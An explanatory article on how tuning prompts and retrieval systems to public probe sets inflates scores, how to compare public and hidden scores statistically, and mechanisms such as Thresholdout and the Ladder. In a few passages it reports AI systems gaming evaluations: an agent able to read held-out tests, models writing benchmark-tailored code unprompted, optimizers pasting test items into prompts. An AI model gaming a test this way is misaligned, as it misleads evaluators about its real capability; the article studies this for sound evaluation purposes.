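# Tuning prompts and retrieval systems to public probe sets, and what the gap between public and hidden scores shows

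## Public probes, hidden probes and the gap between their scores

Developers and evaluators test an AI system by asking it a fixed set of questions and counting the correct answers. Many of these sets are public, so anyone can check a result, but developers can also adjust a system, by hand or with a search program, until it does well on those particular questions. This raises the score even if the system has not become better at the task. To check whether it has, evaluators reword the published questions and compare the public score with a score on questions the developers have never seen.

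In an invented example, a university runs an assistant that answers staff questions by searching the university's rulebooks. Its developers test it on 100 published questions, and it gets 62 right. Over the next month they work through the failures and fix them. One question uses "field trips" where the rulebook uses "excursions", so they add a rule that swaps the phrase. Eleven of the answers are in the facilities handbook, so they rank that handbook higher in the search results. The assistant quoted a superseded edition in a few answers, so they tell it to prefer the latest one. The score rises to 91, but the staff who use the assistant every day notice no difference.

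Nobody cheated, and each repair was sensible on its own. But only the instruction about editions had much chance of helping with other questions, and boosting the facilities handbook probably did some harm, since a question about pensions now brings up pages on room bookings. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), about a competition between AI agents, calls such repairs "targeted error suppression". They can fail because the errors developers see on the public probes are a poor sample of the errors other questions would reveal.

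A *probe* is a single question or task that an evaluator gives a system to measure what it can do. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used the name "LAMA probe" for a whole collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that tested which facts a language model had stored, and they warned that the choice of sentence template affects the result. Interpretability researchers also use "probe" for something different, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations. A *public probe set* consists of probes that developers can read, run and tune against, while a *hidden probe set* is used only for scoring and developers never see its probes.

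*Overfitting* is a gain on the probes used for tuning that does not carry over to new probes of the same kind. Which probes count as the same kind depends on what the system is meant to handle. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of generality that a developer might claim for an agent, a system that takes actions such as browsing or running code. The agent may handle one fixed sort of problem, one task under changing conditions, any task in a domain, or tasks across domains. They argue that the broader the claim, the more the test material must differ from the tuning material. If the university wants an assistant only for its present rulebooks, new questions about those rulebooks are a fair test. A company that hopes to sell the assistant to other universities needs questions about rulebooks its developers have not seen.

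### What developers can change without retraining the model

The assistant is a *retrieval system*, which fetches documents or stored passages and then ranks them or answers from them. It is built on a language model whose weights, the numbers produced by training, stayed the same all month. The developers changed only the parts around the model.

A question passes through several adjustable parts on its way to an answer. The system may rewrite the question into a search query. The search returns candidate passages, and a ranking step orders them, often with extra weight for some kinds of document. The system passes a set number of them to the model, together with written instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Control code decides whether to search again, call a tool or give up. Engineers call the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model its *harness*. In Jarmak (2026),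 in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the harness, retrieval and memory appear beside the model itself as things on which an agent's reliability depends, so work on them is ordinary engineering. Each part can nonetheless absorb details of a public probe set:

| Part | A change likely to help on new questions | A change fitted to the public probes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Prefer the latest edition of a rule | Give every period in days, because the published answers do |
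| Worked examples in the prompt | Show two typical questions with good answers | Show near-copies of the probes that failed |
| Query rewriting | Spell out common abbreviations | Replace "field trip" with "excursion" |
| Ranking boosts | Favour rules that are in force | Favour the handbook that holds eleven of the answers |
| Number of passages fetched | Fetch enough to cover rules that run over several pages | Settle on seven because seven gave the best public score |
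| Tools | Add a calculator for dates | Add a table of the fees that the probes mention |
| Control code | Search again when nothing relevant comes back | Send questions with a certain phrase to a stored answer |

Here, *prompt tuning* means any adjustment of a system's instructions, examples or templates to raise a score. (Machine-learning papers often reserve the term for a narrower technique, in which an algorithm learns numerical vectors that stand in for the words of a prompt.) People can do it by hand, as in the example, or use a program that tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score. Kapoor and colleagues set up one such search, which chose the number and selection of worked examples, the formatting instructions, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A program like this can overfit to the probes without understanding them if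 it tries enough variants.

Tuning is also necessary. A model with a clumsy prompt may fail at tasks it can do, so an evaluator who never improves the prompt will underestimate the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends tuning, provided that the data for tuning are separate from the data behind the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for free experiment, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for a final evaluation that nobody looks at beforehand. It calls neglecting this separation "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in the work. The university's developers made this mistake when they used the same 100 questions to tune their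 system and to test it.

### Test questions in the training data

Training-data contamination is a better-known problem with almost the same symptoms as overfitting through the harness. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model can then reproduce an answer that it would not have worked out. In both cases, the public score is high, scores on new questions are lower, and rewording the public questions may also lower the score.

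Contamination and overfitting by tuning have different causes, though. Contamination happens during training and alters the model's weights, so it affects every product built on the model, including those whose developers never opened the probe set. Overfitting by tuning happens later, in the harness, so it can occur even when the model's training ended years before anyone wrote the probes. Kapoor and colleagues consider it the more serious danger for agents, because agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred tasks, and because developers can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent. They point out that in the extreme case, a lookup table of answers could score 100 percent on many of these benchmarks.

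The two problems need different remedies. An evaluator can address contamination by writing new probes after the model's training has ended, or a model developer can filter the training data and train again. Neither step removes a special-case rule, such as one about field trips, from the assistant. Someone has to take out those rules and choose the remaining settings using data that are not used for the final score.

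An evaluator can swap parts to test whether a system's advantage on the public probes comes from the model's weights or from the harness. If the same model still does suspiciously well on those probes with a plain, untuned prompt, the weights are the more likely source. If the advantage remains when the evaluator puts a different model in the same harness, the harness is the more likely source. Neither swap is conclusive, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the advantage may come from both sources.

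If the published questions and answers are on a web page that the system can search, it may retrieve the answers even when the model has not memorized them and nobody has tuned the system to the probes. The International Network lists searches for benchmark answers among the loopholes that evaluators should watch for, and advises switching off internet access where the task does not need it.

### Held-out and hidden probes

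A *held-out set* consists of probes that developers have set aside from tuning but that they, and everyone else, may still be able to read, while a *hidden set* consists of probes that developers cannot see. Evaluators often use the two terms interchangeably. The protection of a held-out set depends on the developers' discipline, and it weakens each time someone looks at the held-out failures and then adjusts the prompt. A hidden set depends less on that discipline, but hiding probes from developers is not enough if the system itself can reach them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a coding task in which the agent could read the held-out tests in its own workspace.

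In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, because outsiders have little reason to trust a secret test whose purpose and validation they cannot examine. Content covers the questions, the answer keys, the rule that matches answers to keys, and the way item scores add up to a total. Design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

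Probe sets have three degrees of secrecy. Public probes are open to all. Fully private probes never leave the evaluator's control, because the evaluator runs the system in a closed environment. NIST, the US standards agency, offers this type of testing in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, with "blind" data in a "sequestered environment". Between public and fully private probes are those used to test a commercial model that its owner offers only over the internet. A closed environment is hard to arrange for such a model, so the evaluator has to send each question in full to the owner's computers, where, as Truong and colleagues warn, the owner may log it.

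A *semi-private set* consists of probes that are unpublished but exposed to outside companies during testing. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, uses the term. It asks model providers not to retain any of the data, but acknowledges that some leakage remains possible. *Probe leakage* occurs when developers learn hidden probes, their answers or their scoring rules, or when the system can access them. Some evaluators plan for leakage. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a published part, an unpublished part for scoring, and a reserve to replace the unpublished part if it leaks.

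### Three sources of a gap

Suppose now that someone outside the team writes 100 fresh questions about the same rulebooks and keeps them secret. The assistant answers 68 of them correctly. The *public-hidden gap* is

G = public score − hidden score,

which in this case comes to 91 − 68 = 23 percentage points.

Both scores must come from the same system, with the same model version, harness, settings and scoring. Scoring is harder to keep the same when answers are long. A program can compare a one-line answer with a key, but for a report of several pages, evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another system's output. They may give the judge a list of *nuggets*, question-and-answer pairs that each state one fact a good report should contain. If a lenient judge scores the public probes and a strict judge scores the hidden ones, G will include the difference between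 the judges.

Even with identical scoring, a gap has three possible sources. The first is overfitting, where the developers fitted the system to the public probes or the model's training data included them. The second is difficulty, since the hidden probes may be harder, for instance because their author looked for edge cases in the rulebooks. The third is chance, since any 100 probes are a sample, and a different 100 from the same author would have given a somewhat different score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) similarly split the difference between image classifiers' scores on an old and a new test set into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and random sampling error. They add that for a single model it is unclear how to tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Using more probes reduces the effect of chance by an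 amount that can be estimated statistically, but it doesn't remove a difference in difficulty.

Benchmark makers disagree about what a gap between public and hidden scores shows. According to *NitiBench+*, a new model that scores far higher on the published part than on the secret part "has seen" the published part. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, also has a public and a private half, but it treats gaps between them as a reason for further checking and explicitly does not treat them as direct evidence of memorization. The cautious reading is the better default. The bolder reading is somewhat more defensible for *NitiBench+*, because its makers drew the two parts to be alike, which makes a difference in difficulty a less likely explanation for the gap. Even so, "has seen" leaves open whether the questions entered through training or through someone's work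 on the prompt.

The sources of the gap can also offset each other. If the hidden probes had been easier than the public ones, the assistant might have scored 85 on them, and the six-point gap would have concealed most of the overfitting. A leak of the hidden probes can make the gap misleadingly small too.

If there is no hidden set, evaluators can write *paraphrased probes*, which are public probes reworded so that the correct answer stays the same. A paraphrased probe asks for the same fact from the same page, so it should be about as difficult as the original if its wording is as clear. This check catches only some kinds of overfitting. The substitution rule no longer fires when a question uses "student outings" instead of "field trips". But the push for the facilities handbook works as well as before, because the answer is still in that handbook.

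## How tuning raises a score, and what a gap can prove

The university's developers read the failed questions before they wrote their repairs. A public score can also rise without anyone reading the questions, if someone tries several prompts and keeps the one that scores highest.

### Choosing the best of several prompts

Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, meaning that each would correctly answer 70 percent of an endless supply of similar questions. A developer runs each of them on 100 public probes. The scores will differ, since any particular 100 questions suit some prompts better than others. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation:

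√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. If the prompts succeed and fail independently of each other, the highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, at about 78.6 percent. On new questions the winning prompt falls back to 70. The developer therefore sees a public-hidden gap of almost nine points, although the prompt contains nothing about the probes and is no better than the 19 it beat.

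The gain grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks as the probe set gets larger. This table gives the average public score of the best prompt when every prompt's true accuracy is 70 percent:

| Prompts tried | 100 probes | 500 probes | 2,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| 20 | 78.6 | 73.8 | 71.9 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Choosing the best of 20 real prompts gains less than it would if the prompts were independent, because prompts for the same model mostly succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. An easy batch of questions raises every score together, so choosing the highest score benefits only from the luck that differs between prompts. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the gain, and the best of 20 prompts averages 74.3 instead of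 78.6. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect for image classifiers, whose similarity keeps a test set useful for longer than the theory for unrelated models would suggest.

Prompts also differ in quality, so the highest scorer tends to be both better and luckier than the rest. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 70 percent with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same amount of variation that chance adds to their scores. The winner then averages about 82 percent on the public probes and 76 percent on new ones. Tuning has improved true accuracy by about six points, even though the public score is still about six points higher than the score on new probes.

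Experiments with automatic prompt search show this mixture. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 runs returned an edited prompt, and on average those prompts gained 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on separate test examples, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent's prompts on 24 tasks and then scored them on 500 tasks about other topics. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on the new tasks, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the shortfall to selection on a small sample with a noisy LLM judge, not to memorized tasks. A noisy judge makes selection worse because a prompt can be chosen for lucky grades as well as for tasks that happen to suit it.

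Small sets can also hide real differences. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) each got 16 of 24 development examples right but scored 8.34 points apart on 120 held-out ones. A score of 16 out of 24 has a standard error of nearly ten points, so the tie gave very little information about which prompt was better.

### Prompts written after seeing a score

An evaluator who knows how many prompts a developer tried can allow for the selection, provided the developer fixed all of them beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one prompt's score on n probes misses its true accuracy by more than ε to 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of k prompts misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

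ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k scores is within ε of its prompt's true accuracy, including the score of the prompt the developer picks. This follows from the *union bound*, which holds even when the prompts' scores are correlated.

For 20 prompts, 100 probes and a 5 percent failure probability, ε is 18 points. This is much larger than the expected gain of 8.6 points because the bound must hold even for unlucky draws, whatever the true accuracy. Going from 20 prompts to 100 adds only two points to ε because k appears inside a logarithm. Reducing ε to three points for 20 prompts takes about 3,700 probes.

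The formula requires a list of prompts fixed before any of them is scored. A developer who writes the second prompt after seeing the first score has no such list. A score on 100 probes can take 101 values, and each might have led to a different second prompt, each of those to 101 different third prompts, and so on. The final prompt therefore depends on the probes, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a prompt chosen independently of them. Counting every prompt the developer might have written makes the formula valid again, but over 20 rounds there are roughly 101¹⁹ of them. Using this number for k gives an ε of 68 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

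In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on a leaderboard that scores answers to yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that do at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On average, the kept sheets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting sheet beats 50 percent by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of questions scored, while picking the single best sheet would gain only about √((ln k)/n). On questions outside the leaderboard's sample, the majority vote still does no better than chance.

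An honest analyst can get the same result by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in both sets, builds a classifier from the 500 strongest, and tests it on the held-out examples. It scores over 63 percent there, though no classifier can be expected to do better than 50 percent on new data of this kind. The score is inflated because the analyst used the held-out examples both to choose attributes and to test the classifier. A developer does much the same thing by keeping every prompt edit that raises the score by a point and then reporting the final prompt's score on the same probes.

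### Two ways to protect a reused test set

An evaluator can let developers test many times against a hidden set by limiting what each test reveals. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, which builds on their earlier *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), places a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the hidden probes. The developer has full access to a public set. For each prompt the developer submits, the program does the following:

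1. It computes the prompt's score on the public probes and on the hidden ones.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, for example four points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the public score. The developer already knows that number and learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hidden score with a little noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
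5. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

For a prompt with a public score of 80 and a hidden score of 78, the developer would see 80. Checking the university's assistant, which scored 91 and 68, would use one unit and return about 69.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person. Here it ensures that replacing any single hidden probe would barely change the likelihood of any answer, so the developer cannot learn enough about individual probes to fit them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of prompts can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

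Those are statements about growth, and the constants in the proof are enormous. For 100 prompts, a budget of 10, a tolerance of five points and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million hidden probes. Dwork and colleagues say they do not intend the proof's settings for direct use. They used looser settings in their simulation, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 percent. For a benchmark of a few hundred probes, then, simulation and the logic of the proof support the method, but the theorem provides no usable guarantee.

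Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and gives a weaker guarantee. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so the Ladder doesn't reveal the scores of submissions that fail to improve on it. The organizer chooses a step size, say five points. If a submission beats the displayed score by more than the step, the Ladder displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of five. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Suppose the first submission scores 62 on the hidden set, which the Ladder displays as 60. If a second scores 64, the display stays at 60, and its author can't tell whether the change helped a little or did harm. If a third scores 67, it beats 60 by more than five points, so the Ladder displays 65.

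With a step of five points, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive, which limits the number of different histories a developer might have reacted to. Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the union bound to them. Any history of 1,000 submissions can be specified in 358 bits, while full scores on 100 probes would take about 6,650 bits. With only 20 submissions, the Ladder has no such advantage. They prove that, with a suitable step, the displayed score after k submissions on n probes stays within about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far, up to a constant factor. The guarantee covers only the best result, not each submission's score. Guaranteeing an error of at most ten points after 1,000 submissions, with a step of five, requires tens of thousands of probes.

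Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They call this test primarily heuristic because it doesn't account for repeated testing or the developer's reactions to earlier results.

Organizers can weaken the Ladder by how they use it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), publishing many rankings of the same submissions causes a similar problem, because many more submissions can then come first in some ranking and trigger new feedback. For agents that repeatedly revise themselves against one benchmark,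 *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that gives less feedback than the Ladder, returning only a decision on each revision. The paper also notes that reused benchmarks have often shown less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. One likely reason is that many developers respond only to convincing improvements and so behave as if a Ladder were in place, as Blum and Hardt observe.

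Both mechanisms assume that the developer sees only the program's replies, so they cannot protect a public probe set.

### How much a short prompt can memorize

Those who expect little overfitting from prompts have a good argument. A language model has billions of adjustable weights, while a prompt may consist of ten words, and ten words cannot hold the answers to thousands of questions. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, turn this into a bound. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L prompts of length L, and the union bound can cover all of them at once:

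true error ≤ error on the tuning set + √((L ln V + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This covers every prompt the developer could have written, so it doesn't matter how many they tried or whether they looked at the scores between attempts. The objection that ruled out the earlier formula therefore doesn't apply.

Counting all prompts equally makes the bound looser than necessary, because most strings of ten tokens are gibberish that no developer would write. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use a language model to assign each prompt a probability P and replace L ln V with −ln P, with small changes to the other terms. This gives a tighter bound for prompts that read like ordinary text. Their experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with short descriptions, with one prompt for each class. For hand-written prompts on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the plain count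 bounded the error at 44.8 percent and the language-model version bounded it at 31.9 percent. The measured test error was 25.6 percent, so the second bound was unusually close for this kind of theory.

Researchers tried to make prompts overfit. A program searched the vocabulary token by token for choices that raised accuracy on the tuning images, some of which had random labels. A system with enough capacity would have memorized the random labels, but with these prompts, accuracy fell on both the tuning and test images as the share of random labels rose.

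Some later experiments with language models also fit the low-capacity view. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts automatically on 150 clinical notes and found only small differences in agreement between those notes and 150 held-out ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a gain of 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, and considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence. But on 19 cases, 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases. If only two results differed, both would be improvements a quarter of the time even if the change had no effect. The clinical result is better support because it has more held-out data.

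The capacity argument is weaker when there are fewer probes. For a ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin is 3.3 points on 50,000 examples but 75 points on 100 probes. Akinwande and colleagues' own prompts overfitted when tuned on only 20 images for each of ten classes, with an error of 2.0 percent on the tuning images and 13.8 percent on the test images. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) states that bounds of this type are uninformative below about 1,000 examples. The agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues worried about are smaller than that.

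Madras and colleagues searched for prompts to detect hate speech. When the search maximized accuracy alone, it produced a long question listing race, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, with an error of 8.7 percent on the tuning examples and 14.1 percent on the test examples. When it also penalized unlikely prompts, it produced "Is this hate speech?", with errors of 13.1 and 11.2 percent. The short prompt did worse on the tuning examples but better on the test examples, which is the direction the theory predicts. However, the test difference is only about three points and comes from a single dataset.

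Prompt length is a second limit. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a prompt to carry over reliably to new questions, whatever the model and the data, the number of probes must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. The paper also constructs a model for which some sufficiently long prompt solves nearly all the sampled questions and almost nothing else. For 100 probes and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula puts the necessary length at about 46 tokens, or two sentences. This means that shortness alone cannot rule out memorization once a prompt reaches that length, although the result does not show that two ordinary sentences would have the same effect on a commercial model. The instructions of a working agent are usually far longer.

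Stored examples use up this capacity quickly. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that an automatic optimizer that sees all its successes and failures could raise its score by pasting the items or paraphrases of them into the prompt. A retrieval system can hold even more in its index, ranking weights and stored answers, none of which count towards the prompt's length. The theory still applies in principle, but L would have to cover everything the developers changed, which makes the bound useless for a system with a stored table of answers.

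The case closest to the university's assistant is a prompt with rules written for single questions. A rule such as "Replace 'field trip' with 'excursion'" takes about ten tokens and gains one point on a set of 100 probes. A dozen such rules take over 100 tokens, well past the length at which Yu and colleagues' guarantee is useful. *TextReg* (2026) reports that overfit prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions tied to particular samples, so a developer can look for overfitting by reading the prompt. It also warns that an optimized prompt may do well on held-out questions from the same source but worse on related tasks, a failure that no capacity bound covers. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models that wrote and revised programs to raise a benchmark score produced code tailored to the benchmark itself, though no one had asked them to cheat.

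*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) brings the two lines of theory together in experiments with AI agents that do machine-learning research. After one agent had improved a model over many rounds of testing, another could reproduce most of the improvement from a 32-token summary. One bit of feedback per round, as in the Ladder, worked at least as well as full scores. The agents had apparently found general improvements that took few words to describe. However, giving the same agents access to the validation data could steer them into overfitting. Developers normally have this access with public probes, so the reassuring results apply mainly to those who look only at scores.

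### Testing whether a gap exceeds chance

Theory says that tuning can produce a gap, but an evaluator with two scores has to decide what a particular gap means. Take a system that gets 90 percent on 500 public probes and 84 percent on 100 hidden ones. If the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.039.

The 6-point gap is about 1.5 times its standard error of 3.9. If the system's true accuracy were the same on both kinds of probe, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in eight. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no overfitting to a great deal of it. A "not significant" gap therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the system generalizes.

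Nearly nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from the 100 hidden probes, so adding public ones would barely reduce it. With about 480 hidden probes, a true gap of six points would produce a significant result four times out of five. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes hidden sets of only four to eight cases, where one case moves the score by 12 to 25 points.

The result for the university's assistant is clearer. Its 23-point gap, measured on 100 public and 100 hidden probes, has a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation. This calculation assumes that the probes are independent. If ten hidden questions concern the same page of the rulebook, one retrieval failure can make the assistant miss all ten, and the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated standard error. A model that answers differently from run to run, or an inconsistent judge, adds further uncertainty.

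Comparing two systems on the same probes is more precise, because hard questions lower both scores and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) compares two harnesses for the same model on 400 public reasoning tasks. The better harness led by 9.75 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.50 to 13.25. Treating the scores as independent would have made that interval about twice as wide. Moghe and Chin add that public-set results may overstate performance on the semi-private tasks. The narrow interval doesn't address that concern, since the lead could be real on the public tasks and smaller on others.

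### Subtracting the gap of a reference system

A significant gap may still mean only that the hidden probes are harder. If so, a system that nobody tuned should also do worse on them, and its gap can serve as an estimate of the difference in difficulty:

| System | Public score | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Untuned reference | 70 | 64 | 6 |

The difference in difficulty accounts for 6 of the tuned system's 12 points, and the excess of 6 is the estimate of overfitting.

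This assumes that, without overfitting, the tuned system would have lost as many points as the reference did between the public and hidden probes. The losses might differ because the systems start at such different levels. A system at 90 percent has already solved most of the easy questions, and the extra difficulty may affect it less than a system at 70, or more if the hidden set adds mainly very hard questions. Statisticians often compare percentages through odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. The reference's odds fell from 2.33 to 1.78, and the same proportional fall would take the tuned system from 90 percent to about 87. On that scale the excess is 9 points instead of 6. The scores alone are not enough to determine which scale is right.

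The evaluator can avoid part of the problem by scoring several reference systems of different ability, which shows how hidden scores usually vary with public ones. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contaminated training data, uses reference models to estimate how scores on the original benchmark relate to scores on a comparison set, and allows that relation to be curved. A plain comparison of the two averages raised false alarms when the original benchmark was made slightly easier than the comparison set. *ConStat* also resamples the reference models when it computes significance, because a relation estimated from only a few models is uncertain.

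Even one reference system adds uncertainty. If the sets in the table hold 500 public and 100 hidden probes, and we treat all four scores as independent, the 6-point excess has a standard error of 6.8 points. Running both systems on the same probes would typically reduce the standard error, to about 5 points if their successes are moderately correlated. The correction removes a bias, but the evaluator may need a much larger hidden set to detect the excess that remains.

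The choice of reference determines what the excess measures. If the reference is the same model with a plain prompt, any contamination of the model's weights affects both systems and largely cancels, so the excess probably comes from the harness. If the reference is a different model that has never seen the public probes, the excess also includes contamination. If someone has quietly tuned the reference on the public probes, the subtraction removes overfitting along with difficulty and hides the effect.

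A different mix of questions in the two sets can also produce a gap. If the public set contains more questions about long documents, and the developers improved the handling of long documents, the tuned system will legitimately gain more on the public set. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the two systems within each type of question. Even if an excess remains, the evaluator can't tell from it how the developers produced it. On 500 probes, choosing the best-scoring of 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of around 90 percent, can raise the public score by up to 2.5 points even if nobody has read a question.

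## Experiments that tune on one set of tasks and test on another

Researchers can learn more about a gap between public and hidden scores if they do the tuning themselves, because they then know which probes were used for tuning and how the system scored without it. They tune on some probes, set others aside, and score the system on both sets before and after tuning. What they can learn still depends on how the two sets differ, as researchers found when they tried to improve the prompts for LAMA.

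### Better prompts for LAMA

Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test, from facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. For each relation, they wrote one template with a blank for the object, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model passes if its most probable word for the blank is the correct one. Later work mostly used the part of LAMA that covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with up to 1,000 facts per relation. Most of these experiments used BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

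Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knew, because the choice of template matters. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and turned the connecting words into a template. They also translated templates into German and back to get paraphrases. For religion, the mined template "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than the hand-written "x is affiliated with the y religion". Across all relations, the best single prompts raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6.

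Jiang and colleagues chose the prompts and weights using Wikidata facts that were not in LAMA. This was a clean test by the usual standard, and the gain carried over to new facts. But the answers for some relations are very unevenly distributed. For example, French is the answer to more than half of the questions about native languages. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0 percent without any knowledge of the subjects.

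Jiang and colleagues noticed this problem and calculated a second accuracy that counts every distinct answer equally. The guesser scores 2.2 percent on this measure. For the smaller BERT, the best single prompts did no better than the hand-written ones, at 22.8 percent. The gain from combining prompts shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8, so more than half of it had depended on common answers.

The tuned weights also worked on other models. The smaller BERT got its best result, 40.1 percent, with weights the researchers had tuned on the larger one, so the tuning is unlikely to have merely fitted the quirks of one model. This result doesn't address the uneven answers, because the researchers tested both models on the same facts.

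### A probe set without common answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, made a probe set on which favouring common answers would not help. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they did the following:

1. From Wikidata, they sampled 50,000 facts with one-word answers and removed those whose answer was missing from the model's vocabulary.
2. They grouped the facts by answer and found the median group size.
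3. They deleted every group smaller than the median and randomly cut every larger group down to it.

The result, WIKI-UNI, has about 70,000 facts, and every answer within a relation occurs equally often. On average, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48 percent of its facts in LAMA, compared with 8 percent in WIKI-UNI.

With the hand-written prompts, the larger BERT's mean precision (the share of blanks it filled correctly, averaged over relations) fell from 30.36 percent on LAMA to 16.47 percent on WIKI-UNI. The distribution of its predictions hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers made up 58 percent of its predictions on LAMA and 52 percent on WIKI-UNI, where they were correct far less often. In more than half of the relations, its answer frequencies on the two sets had a correlation above 0.8. RoBERTa behaved similarly, and its mean precision fell from 23.65 to 13.59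 percent.

The fall in precision is weak evidence by itself, because WIKI-UNI may be harder than LAMA. LAMA's facts came from a collection already matched to Wikipedia sentences, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues sampled directly from Wikidata, so some of their facts may not have been in BERT's training data. The unchanged predictions are better evidence of how the model arrived at its answers, although a model may also fall back on common answers when the subject is unfamiliar.

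Cao and colleagues therefore tested how much of an answer came from the template. They blanked out the subject as well as the answer, leaving "___ was born in ___", and recorded BERT's predictions for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with those BERT made when the subject was included.

They then compared the preferences with LAMA's actual answers, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence averaged 12.27 for the hand-written prompts, 10.40 for the mined ones and 10.27 for prompts that a search program had found. Precision on LAMA rose in the same order, from 30.36 to 39.49 and 40.36 percent, so the prompts whose preferences were closer to LAMA's answers scored higher.

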